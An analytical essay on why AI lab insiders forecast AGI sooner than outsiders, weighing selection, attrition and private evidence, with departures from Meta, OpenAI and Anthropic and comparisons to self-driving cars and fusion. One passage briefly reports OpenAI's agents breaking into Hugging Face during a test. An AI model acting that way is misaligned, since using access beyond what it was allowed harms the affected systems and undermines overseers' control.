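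Keeping the same date as years pass without AGI still requires some change of mind. Each passing year rules out the earliest part of a forecast, so the midpoint of the rest moves later. By December 2025, about 43% of the probability in Legg's 2011 curve lay in the past. If he had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, his 50% date should have been about 2030. He said 2028, so other evidence, public or private, had presumably moved his date about two years earlier.

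Legg's reasons appear to have changed more than his date. In 2023 he traced the forecast to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that he had read in about 2001. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially, making algorithms that could use them more valuable. He worked out that in the 2020s models would train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. His 2009 post contains the argument about computing power but not the one about data, and it relies heavily on neuroscience. Legg may simply have left the data argument out of the post. But if he kept the date while his reasons changed, the date may not have depended very closely on those reasons.

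A founder can also help to make his own forecast come true. In 2011 Legg predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Gato, a single model that could handle text, images, games and a robot arm, came closest. Legg's own company, DeepMind, built it and released it in 2022, about two and a half years late. Hindsight also affects which forecasts get attention. People read Legg's old posts today largely because DeepMind succeeded, and they are much less likely to hear from someone who predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010.

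DeepMind's later results therefore did not cause Legg's short timeline, but they may still support it. If deep learning had stalled in 2015, he would have had good reason to move his date to 2050, and the progress since then is a reason not to. Most of that progress is public, so outsiders can judge it. His private evidence can explain at most why his date moved about two years earlier, unless it also kept him from moving the date later.

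## Who leaves, and what they believe

Departures shorten a lab's average timeline only if the people who leave expect AGI later than the people who stay. Some of the best-known people to leave expected it very soon. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because they feared the labs would build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Yann LeCun, who left Meta, thinks the labs are pursuing the wrong technology.

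| Person | Left | View, with its date | What he did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Meta, announced November 2025 | Large language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (September 2026) | Executive chair of AMI Labs |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | AGI around 2030 (November 2025) | AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Potentially dangerous, very advanced systems by the end of 2027 (November 2026) | Plans to work for a non-profit |
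| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Perhaps agents smarter than any human within a couple of years (September 2026) | METR, the testing organisation |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI, February 2024 | AGI about ten years away (October 2025) | A start-up, then Anthropic from May 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | 5 to 20 years to a system that learns as well as a person (November 2025) | Safe Superintelligence, his own company |

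None of the six has said that he left because AGI was too far away.

### Meta changes its staff

At Meta, a failed product changed the mix of staff within a few months. The company released its flagship language model, Llama 4, in April 2025 to a poor reception. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the scores. He said Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many of its people had left and many more would.

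Zuckerberg looked for replacements. Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its new Superintelligence Labs. Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, reports that Meta offered other researchers contracts worth several hundred million dollars, while The Decoder puts the highest offers at $100 million. After about twelve years at Meta, LeCun now reported to Wang, who was in his late twenties. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some at the research laboratory LeCun had founded, but spared Wang's team of model builders. LeCun announced the next month that he was leaving.

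LeCun calls large language models (LLMs) a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and he described Meta's recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning wholly convinced by LLMs. If he is right about the recruits, Meta hired many people who already believed in scaling.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, half of whom expect AGI in 20 years and half in 8, for an average of 14 years. It hires 50 people who expect AGI in 5 years, and the average falls to 11. Then 30 of the researchers who expect it in 20 years leave, and the average falls to 8.75, although nobody has changed their forecast. If only one of those 30 had left, even the most famous, the average would have fallen by about three weeks. LeCun's exit can therefore have had little effect on Meta's average, except through the people he would otherwise have hired or kept.

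His description is also weak evidence of what the recruits believe. He was their critic and gave no numbers, and someone can consider LLMs the best technology available while still expecting AGI to be decades away. An offer of $100 million will attract people who don't much mind which technology they work on. The people Zuckerberg sidelined after Llama 4 had also been building language models. Meta largely replaced them with better-paid LLM researchers, so the average opinion there may have changed less than the turnover suggests.

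### Why LeCun left

LeCun disagreed with the labs well before he left Meta. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among the research leaders who thought AGI was decades away. He stayed at Meta for more than another year, so his disagreement alone can't explain why he left when he did.

LeCun's authority changed in 2025, and with it his freedom to choose his research. When the *Financial Times* asked him about Wang, he replied that you don't tell a researcher what to do, least of all a researcher like himself. He complained that the product teams had ignored his laboratory's new ideas in favour of safe, proven ones. He said staying eventually became "politically difficult".

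But LeCun may have lost authority because of his beliefs. If he had agreed with Zuckerberg about LLMs, Zuckerberg might have put him in charge of the new lab instead of placing a much younger man above him. LeCun was sure that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop publicly calling LLMs a dead end. A company can lose its sceptics even if none of them resigns over a forecast, because managers give money and authority to believers and the sceptics have less and less to do.

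Meta had a reasonable case for its choices. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, and a chief executive who believes this will naturally fund the method that is producing results. LeCun says that Zuckerberg liked his research, and when LeCun announced his exit he said that Meta would be a partner of his new company, which suggests that it still saw some value in his ideas. Meta had also denied the worst rumour about Llama 4, that it had trained the model on the benchmarks' test questions, though LeCun's charge is a different one. LeCun, who blames Zuckerberg's pressure to move faster, was not well placed to judge what went wrong, since he says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

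The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, builds world models, which learn from video and spatial data how the physical world behaves. LeCun's architecture builds an internal representation of its surroundings (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026), whereas an LLM learns mostly to predict the next word. Around the time he left Meta, LeCun expected early "baby" versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years after that.

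If those systems do what LeCun hopes, his timeline is shorter than that of most outside experts. This is hard to reconcile with "decades", though Goldman was summarising three people, whose views may have differed. Either way, LeCun's exit is better evidence that labs lose people who doubt LLMs than that they lose people with long timelines.

He repeated his low opinion of LLMs at a conference in July 2026 and, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, gave it there as his reason for leaving Meta to build world models. He said much the same in Paris in September.

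### OpenAI's safety researchers

The dates of Kokotajlo's forecasts are unusually well documented. In August 2021, before he worked at a frontier lab, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI progress. He joined OpenAI in 2022. In a published debate in November 2023, he said the automation of nearly all remote jobs was about four years away, while the two other forecasters said 13 and 40 years. He quit in April 2024. That June, the *New York Times* reported that in an earlier job he had predicted AGI would arrive in about 2050, and that he now gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

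So his date moved about 23 years earlier. Some of that shift probably happened before he joined, since the 2021 scenario already assumed rapid progress. After he left, his date moved a little later. His median was 2028 when he and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and around 2030 by that November. Distance from his old colleagues may have contributed, but the reason he gave publicly was that progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The three-year change is also small compared with the two-decade gap between insiders and outsiders, so a year and a half after leaving OpenAI, his forecast was still not a typical outsider's.

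Kokotajlo left because he took the forecast seriously. He told Goldman that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for what would follow. He had begun to think about leaving before November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which "sealed the deal" for Kokotajlo. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what staff could publish.

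In August 2024 he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, so about 47% had left. This is one former employee's count, made four months after he left, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products. In a reply that Goldman added a day later, OpenAI defended its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate" but did not offer a different number.

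Kokotajlo could not speak for the others, but he suspected that they agreed with him. At least one, co-founder John Schulman, had a short timeline. He said before he left that AGI might be possible in two to three years, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Schulman moved to Anthropic, as did Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. Like Anthropic's founders before them, they left OpenAI but kept working at the frontier labs, so their moves did not change the average timeline across those labs.

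The departures also can't have changed the average forecast at OpenAI much, though they mattered far more to the safety group itself. If the company had 2,000 employees, and the 14 safety researchers who left expected AGI in 4 years while everyone else expected it in 10, the average would have risen by about two weeks.

Kokotajlo also warned of groupthink among those who stayed, saying that majority opinion and incentives shape which views count as reasonable at the company. He was explaining why labs conclude that winning the race to AGI themselves would be good for humanity, but the same pressures could easily affect their forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

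### Coxon and the compute chart

Of the people who have left AI laboratories, Coxon comes closest to saying that private evidence made him leave. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

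*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the researcher called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He didn't think it was cutting corners on safety yet, but he expected competition to force it to. He said colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Coxon said one slide from its presentation to investors was an important factor in his decision. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes it as a chart of the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means Anthropic can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady percentage growth would appear as a straight line and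 accelerating growth as a line that bends upwards. Coxon saw such a bend and called the progress "superexponential". He said Anthropic could already retrain Mythos, the model behind its jump in ability that spring, with a fraction of the computing power it first needed.

The chart ends a month after Coxon resigned, so he presumably means he had seen the data behind it. Outsiders can't learn much from the published version, because the vertical axis has no numbers and, according to a footnote, the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless. Thariq, who had worked on Anthropic's coding product until October, replied that such wording was standard legal text and that people should take the chart seriously. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality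 agreement. He also conceded that the chart does not strictly imply that software improvements alone would set off an intelligence explosion.

An efficiency trend that only insiders can see is a good example of private evidence, but Anthropic showed investors a version of it about two months after he left. This fits Narayanan and colleagues' argument that a lab's informational advantage lasts only months, although the numbers, which matter most, are still secret. And many of the people who worked with the same data stayed.

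Coxon's fears did not set him apart from the colleagues who stayed, either. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but he still thought it right to work there.

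Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned about AI. If that is true, it may be because senior staff know more, because they joined earlier, when the mission was the main reason to come, or because people who worry about AI are more likely to be promoted at a company founded out of that worry.

Far more worried employees seem to stay than leave. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counts that letter and Coxon's exit among at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023. Few people would ask to slow down something they thought was fifty years away, though concern about speed doesn't imply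 a specific timeline.

LeCun and Coxon also disagree about what public evidence shows. Coxon told Axios that the danger was evident in the recent hacking incidents at the labs, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. LeCun says that those agents did what they were told in a badly designed enclosure, and that such incidents are entirely preventable (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). He has "zero concerns" about human extinction.

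If labs lose people like LeCun and people like Coxon, the average forecast of their staff may not change. Suppose five equal groups of staff expect AGI in 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 years, for an average of 8 years. If the first and last groups leave, the average is still 8, but the range shrinks from 12 years to 6. An outsider might think the staff agree more because they saw the same convincing evidence, when the change came from people leaving.

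### Karpathy and Sutskever

Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding researchers. He left in 2017 for Tesla, came back in 2023, and left again in February 2024 to start an education company. On 17 October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about a decade away. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes him as saying in the same interview that the industry was pretending its coding agents were amazing when much of their output was "slop". He preferred to write code with autocomplete.

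By 26 December Andrej Karpathy had changed his mind about the agents. He wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to use the new tools properly. On 19 May 2026 he joined Anthropic. The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* reports that he would start a team there to use Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up pretraining research.

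Public evidence seems to have persuaded Karpathy, who changed his mind while using products anyone could buy and joined Anthropic five months later. Someone surveying Anthropic's staff that summer might still have attributed his enthusiasm to something he had learned there.

He gave no new date for AGI in either remark, so he may still expect it around 2035. If so, Anthropic hired a prominent researcher for work central to its plans even though his timeline was several years longer than its chief executive's. His move would also have made forecasts look more cautious both inside and outside the labs, because 2035 is later than most lab leaders' dates and earlier than the median outside expert's.

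Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling, left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, where he became chief executive in July 2025. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He seems to have lost some faith in scaling, but he still thought a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. That range runs from roughly when lab leaders expect it to roughly when outside experts do.

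### Why these cases are not a sample

Six people who left, out of the thousands who have worked at these companies, can show that something happens but not how often. They are also unrepresentative, because the public hears mainly from leavers with something alarming to say. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within two days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An engineer who decides that AGI is forty years off and takes a job at a bank has no reason to announce it and would get no headlines if he did.

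Suppose 400 people leave a lab in one year. Of these, 100 expect AGI in 3 years and 300 expect it in 15, so their average is 12 years. One in ten of the first group publicly explains why they left, compared with one in 150 of the second. The public then hears from ten people who expect AGI in 3 years and two who expect it in 15, whose average is 5 years. Most of the people who left had long timelines, as the attrition model predicts, but someone relying on newspapers would conclude that most had short ones.

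Those who do speak often don't give their specific reasons for leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say specifically why he was leaving. Benton was clearer, writing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He had planned to explain his decision later, but wrote when he did because Coxon's resignation had made news that week. One publicized resignation can prompt other people to explain theirs, so these accounts aren't independent observations.

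Contracts can keep leavers quiet too. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the threat the same month, but anyone who had left before then had a strong financial reason to say nothing. People who join a lab also go quiet. Alberto points out that Karpathy liked to share his work and say what he wanted, which he can hardly do at a frontier lab, so his next change of mind may not be public.

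Shares affect what people say even without a contract. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up the company's value. When Anthropic's shares began trading that November, most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Giving up that much money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

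Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, and it is hard to say which way they would bias him. Describing AI as immensely powerful might raise their value, but calling for political action to slow the companies down might lower it. On 9 November he called the shares "blood money" but was reluctant to give them up. Days later he promised to donate the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

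Founders have new reasons to hold the views they express. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, was seeking a $3 billion valuation, which is easier to justify if LLMs are a dead end. But LeCun held that opinion before he founded the company, and it may be why he founded it. It is less clear whether the opinion or the company came first for Sutskever, whose motives Narayanan and colleagues had already questioned.

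## Self-driving cars: engineers who joined and engineers who changed their minds

In 2015 the director of Google's self-driving car project said he hoped his 12-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The boy became old enough for one in about 2019, so we can check that hope against what happened, which we can't yet do for a forecast of AGI in 2028. Google's project resembled a frontier lab in that its engineers had road data that outsiders lacked, and some of them had worked on driverless vehicles for years before a large company took much interest.

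### From the DARPA races to Google

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a series of races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s. In the first, in 2004, Chris Urmson's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a Humvee called Sandstorm. According to *Driven*, a profile of Urmson by the investor Index Ventures, the vehicle got stuck on a bank of earth after about seven miles, and the emergency stop snapped the half shafts of all four wheels. No other robot went further, and nobody won the $1 million prize.

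Urmson said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Chris Urmson* that the main thing he learned from the races was that self-driving could be done, though a doubter could have taken that day as evidence that the problem was hopeless. He had better evidence by the Urban Challenge of 2007. His account, *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, credits a new laser sensor that took over a million distance measurements a second, and digital maps that helped the vehicles predict where other traffic would go. Google started its programme in 2009, and Urmson joined it.

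His belief therefore predates Google's road data, just as Legg's dates predate DeepMind. It didn't rest on private information either, because John Leonard, who led MIT's team in the Urban Challenge, had seen much the same evidence. In 2013 Leonard predicted that he would not see a self-driving taxi in Manhattan in his lifetime. *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google's Autonomous Cars* (Gomes, 2014) reports that he stood by this a year later. Two cases are weak evidence, but the engineer who expected success went to Google, while Leonard was still at MIT.

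In Vanian (2016), *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*, Urmson describes a Google employee with a Porsche who thought the project was "stupid" and took part only because he loved gadgets. The man changed his mind after riding in the car. He was probably a volunteer tester, not an engineer, and Urmson had little reason to tell a conference about riders who stayed unimpressed. But the man came to believe in the project through experience inside the company, so selection can't explain his belief.

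Google's tests also changed its plans. The company told the Senate Commerce Committee that between 2011 and 2013 its employees drove to a freeway, switched on the autonomous mode and monitored the car until their exit. In 2013 Google decided to build a car that needed no human help. It told the senators that this would do the most for safety and serve people without a licence. According to Gomes, another reason was that Google had concluded people couldn't be trusted to keep paying attention. If Google learned this from the tests, then private evidence persuaded it to abandon an easier goal for a harder one and accept a longer wait.

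The group began to scatter in 2016. Anthony Levandowski and Lior Ron, both Google veterans, started the truck company Otto that January, and by May it had about 40 employees, 15 of them former Google engineers, according to Fortune (2016). Urmson left Google the same year and co-founded Aurora. Korosec (2018), in *Meet Aurora, the Ambitious (and Spunky) Self-Driving Car Startup*, describes a company happy to hire "specialists who want to save the world". Urmson told Self Driving Cars 360 that the chance to save lives and make transport more accessible motivated Aurora's staff. Such a mission attracts people who expect the technology to work, though someone could share it and still think success was thirty years away.

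An outsider who asked Google, Otto and Aurora for forecasts would have heard largely from people who had worked together.

### A licence for Urmson's son

Urmson mentioned his son's licence at least twice in 2015. ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020* reports a TED talk in which he said the boy was due to take his test in four and a half years and that he was urging his team to make the test unnecessary. That autumn, *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* (Levin, 2015) reported his answer to a question about when people could buy such a car. Urmson said of his son, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." His son was 12, and Californians can get a licence at 16. Levin noted that most car executives were predicting a decade or more.

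Both remarks point to around late 2019. Neither is quite a forecast, since a manager may set a deadline without thinking there is an even chance of meeting it. Still, Urmson made the second remark in reply to a question about timing, so he must have thought the date was possible.

In late 2019 nobody could buy a car that made a licence unnecessary. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Fully driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Waymo first offered accounts to teenagers in the summer of 2025, in Phoenix, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By December 2026, when Urmson's son was in his twenties, people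 aged 13 and over could ride alone in the eight cities listed in FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, none of which is in California.

Google lengthened its public estimate soon after Urmson's remarks. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Tech On Parade in San Francisco* reports that the company had stopped predicting fully autonomous cars within five years and now estimated five to 30 years, depending on driving conditions. Urmson's own estimate changed too. He told *Slate* in June 2019 that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, service in a handful of cities in five to ten years, and self-driving cars everywhere in 30 to 50 years, according to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*

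The near-term part of that revised forecast was accurate. In May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, which would take about 480 cars if each gave 15 rides a day.

People without Google's road data also came to expect self-driving cars later, so the direction of Urmson's change doesn't show that private evidence lengthened his timeline. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* collected answers from 18,970 members of the public in 128 countries between June 2014 and January 2019, and the later the survey, the fewer people expected most cars to drive themselves soon. Anyone could see by 2019 that the early dates were slipping, though Urmson may have known why sooner and in more detail.

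His longer timeline didn't drive him out of the field, either; he was running Aurora when he gave it. For someone who wants to prevent road deaths, a ten-year delay is disappointing but not much of a reason to find other work. So in a group with a strong enough mission, attrition may do little to shorten the average timeline.

### What the rest of the profession expected

In July 2014 about 560 people attended the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco, and 217 of them answered a survey on when several kinds of automated vehicle would reach the American market. The results appear in Underwood, *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, a University of Michigan report. Underwood had already asked a panel of 20 specialists in robotics, cars and transport the same questions, in three rounds over a year.

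| Milestone | Panel's median | Symposium's median | Middle half of the symposium's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on freeways, with a driver who takes over when alerted | 2018 | 2019 | 2018–2020 |
| Drives on freeways and stops safely by itself if the driver doesn't respond | 2019 | 2020 | 2018–2024 |
| High automation: streets and freeways, with the same ability to stop safely | 2025 | 2025 | 2024–2030 |
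| Full automation: no driver needed, as in a robotic taxi | 2030 | 2030 | 2027–2035 |

The two sets of answers are not independent, because Underwood showed the symposium's attendees the panel's results before asking for their own. This may be why the medians for high and full automation are identical. Members of the panel also saw one another's answers between rounds. Across all the milestones, the number of "never" answers fell from nine in the first round to one in the third. Underwood interprets this as growing confidence, but people who find that they are in a small minority often move towards the majority even when they have learned nothing new about the subject.

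No comparable survey of Google's staff exists, so Urmson's forecast has to stand in for theirs. A car that spares a teenager from getting a licence falls between high and full automation, because it needs no driver but might work only near home. His date was therefore five to ten years earlier than the symposium's. But one of the 20 panelists expected full automation as early as 2019. If about one specialist in twenty was that optimistic, Google could easily have staffed a project with such people, and selection alone could explain the whole gap.

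The organisers also asked attendees when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. According to Gomes, over half would not do so before 2030, a fifth would wait until 2040 or later, and about one in ten never would. Waymo's teenage passengers suggest that some parents in some cities were willing sooner, but trusting the car with a 13-year-old is different from trusting it with a six-year-old, and we don't know how many of those attendees would now use the service.

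Other outsiders were even more doubtful. Academic roboticists told Gomes that cars would need decades to match human drivers in all situations, if they ever did. Nissan had predicted in 2013 that it would be selling self-driving cars by 2020, but at the symposium it scaled this back to cars that could park themselves and drive on freeways. Two years later, the blogger Strether (2016) compared company leaders' predictions with the opinion of Steven Shladover, a Berkeley researcher who had helped Underwood prepare the symposium's questionnaire. Elon Musk expected full automation in a few years, John Zimmer of Lyft within five, and Mark Fields of Ford by 2021, while Shladover said it was not on the horizon.

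Working in the industry did not by itself lead people to forecast such early dates. Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* reports that at a later mobility conference, nearly three-quarters of 300 executives from car, energy and technology companies said Americans would not be able to buy a fully autonomous car before 2030. Tichy found experts in business more optimistic than other experts, but the early dates here came from a much smaller group, the leaders of companies that had staked their reputations on the technology.

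### Why Burnette went into trucks

Don Burnette had the same background as Urmson. He was a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon in the late 2000s, among the people around the DARPA competitions, according to FreightWaves' *Can Kodiak Robotics compete with the big boys of autonomous trucking?* He worked on Google's cars from May 2010 until February 2016, according to Kodiak's *Don Burnette*. He then helped found Otto, a maker of self-driving trucks, and in 2018 founded Kodiak, which also makes them.

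Andreas Wendel, Kodiak's chief technology officer and another former Waymo engineer, told ASME's *Q&A* that passenger cars were hard to make into a great product at Google because customers want to arrive at an exact place and "in the city, that is really hard to do". He and Burnette looked for a use for self-driving that could come "much sooner" and chose trucks, which can stay on the highway and have no passenger to please.

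This is close to a case of private evidence causing attrition. Engineers learned from working on a robotaxi that part of the job was harder than it looked, and they moved to something they thought would arrive sooner. But Wendel gave this explanation while selling trucks, and he didn't give dates or say that a particular result at Google had changed anyone's mind. Burnette also had other possible reasons to leave. Uber bought Otto in August 2016, seven months after it started, and the prospect of such a sale could attract even an engineer who thought robotaxis were a year away.

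Burnette also still believed in self-driving when he left Uber in March 2018. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Otto Co-Founder Launches New Autonomous Truck Startup Company* (2018) reports that he announced Kodiak, with $40 million in funding, a week after Uber gave up on self-driving trucks that summer. Like most of the well-known researchers who left OpenAI, he changed employers and kept working towards much the same goal. If engineers who doubted city driving went to truck companies while those who believed in it stayed at Waymo, each company would have become more confident in its own approach without anyone leaving the field.

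Burnette was too optimistic about trucks as well. In DP Tribune's *Kodiak Robotics’ founder says tight focus on autonomous trucks is working*, a 2021 interview, he said that Kodiak's system could handle anything it met on the highway. The company had just made deliveries between Dallas and Houston without having to switch the system off for safety reasons. Yet its first driverless deliveries came only in 2025, in the oil fields of the Permian Basin, where it now has 20 driverless trucks. The Verge Today's *Kodiak ai self driving truck ceo interview* (2026) describes it as only now ready for the open road. Burnette knew how well his trucks drove with someone in the cab, but he seems to have underestimated how much more he needed before he could take that person out.

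Robotaxis, which Burnette had left for trucking, reached commercial driverless service first. That doesn't prove he and Wendel misread the evidence, because Waymo had far more money. Burnette thought Kodiak needed about $500 million to run trucks commercially without drivers, a tenth of what Waymo had raised from outside investors by 2021. Urmson also moved into trucking. His company, Aurora, was selling self-driving technology to carmakers in 2019, and by December 2025 it was running autonomous trucks on several routes in Texas, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025).

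### Right about the cars, wrong about the dates

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and said earlier in 2026 that it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Its crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, but the company reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023. The Los Angeles Times found that fewer than 1% of this year's crashes in the county caused a suspected serious injury. Tesla removed the safety operators from its taxis in Austin in January 2026 and has more than 400 autonomous vehicles registered there, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. Its other fleets are small, with 24 cars in Fort Worth and five in Miami. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have drivers, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

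The engineers who went from the DARPA races to Google were therefore right that a car could drive itself through a city, but it took longer than they predicted, and how much longer depends on the test. Measured from late 2019, driverless rides reached San Francisco about three years late, and a teenager could ride alone in Phoenix about six years late. A car that anyone can buy and send anywhere without a driver still doesn't exist. The symposium's forecast of 2025 for high automation was closer, though its forecast of 2030 for full automation may yet prove too early. Leonard's prediction now looks too pessimistic, whatever happens in Manhattan. The academics who said it would take decades to match people in every situation have not been refuted.

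Judging the insiders by Waymo alone makes their judgment look better than it was. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022, a year after the date Fields had given for Ford's cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Like Waymo's engineers, the engineers at both companies had private road data and had chosen to work on driverless cars, but their companies still failed. A survey of robotaxi engineers today would miss those who left the field afterwards.

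Even Waymo still struggles with conditions that human drivers handle routinely. It suspended service in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads. In November 2026 it withdrew its cars from every freeway in the country after several traffic incidents, though it still tests on freeways with trained specialists. In 2014 the panel and the symposium expected self-driving cars to operate on freeways several years before city streets, and Burnette and Wendel later built a company on the same idea.

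## Fusion power and Mars flight: working towards a distant goal

No power station sells electricity from nuclear fusion, and nobody has flown to Mars, so we can't fully score the forecasts of people who work towards either goal. Some of their early dates have passed, though, and fusion companies say in a yearly survey when they expect to succeed. The AI labs have no such survey.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Until recently, governments paid for almost all fusion research. Their largest joint project, the ITER reactor in France, is an experiment, not a power plant, and will begin research operations in 2034, according to US ITER (2026). SolarQuarter's *Private Fusion Industry Reaches $14.24 Billion Investment Milestone* (2026) reports that private fusion companies employed 5,606 people in 2026, up from just over 1,000 in 2021.

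### When the companies expect the first plant

The Fusion Industry Association (FIA), which runs the survey, describes itself as a membership organisation that works through "advocacy and education" to speed up commercial fusion (FIA, 2024), so it isn't a neutral pollster. Of the 56 companies it surveyed in 2026, 71% expected a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s" (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026).

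| Survey | Companies | First plant on the grid by the end of 2035 | By the end of the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 | 70% | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 53% | 84% |
| 2026 | 56 | – | 71% |

Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) concludes that confidence has grown since the first survey in 2021, when a little over two-thirds of companies expected fusion electricity in the 2030s. But the 2024 and 2025 figures were both higher than the 2026 figure, so confidence seems to have fallen recently.

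Some of that fall may be an artefact of how the percentages were calculated. The 84% in 2025 was 38 of the 45 companies that answered the question. Those 38 were 72% of all 53 companies in the survey. If the FIA calculated this year's 71% from all 56 companies, opinion has hardly changed in a year.

The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is more reliable, because both years' percentages are shares of respondents. The share expecting a fusion plant by 2035 fell from 70% in the American Nuclear Society's *FIA publishes snapshot in time fusion industry report* to 53% in World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Jones (2025), in *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*, counted 14 companies that expected the first plant in the second half of the 2030s, up from seven the year before.

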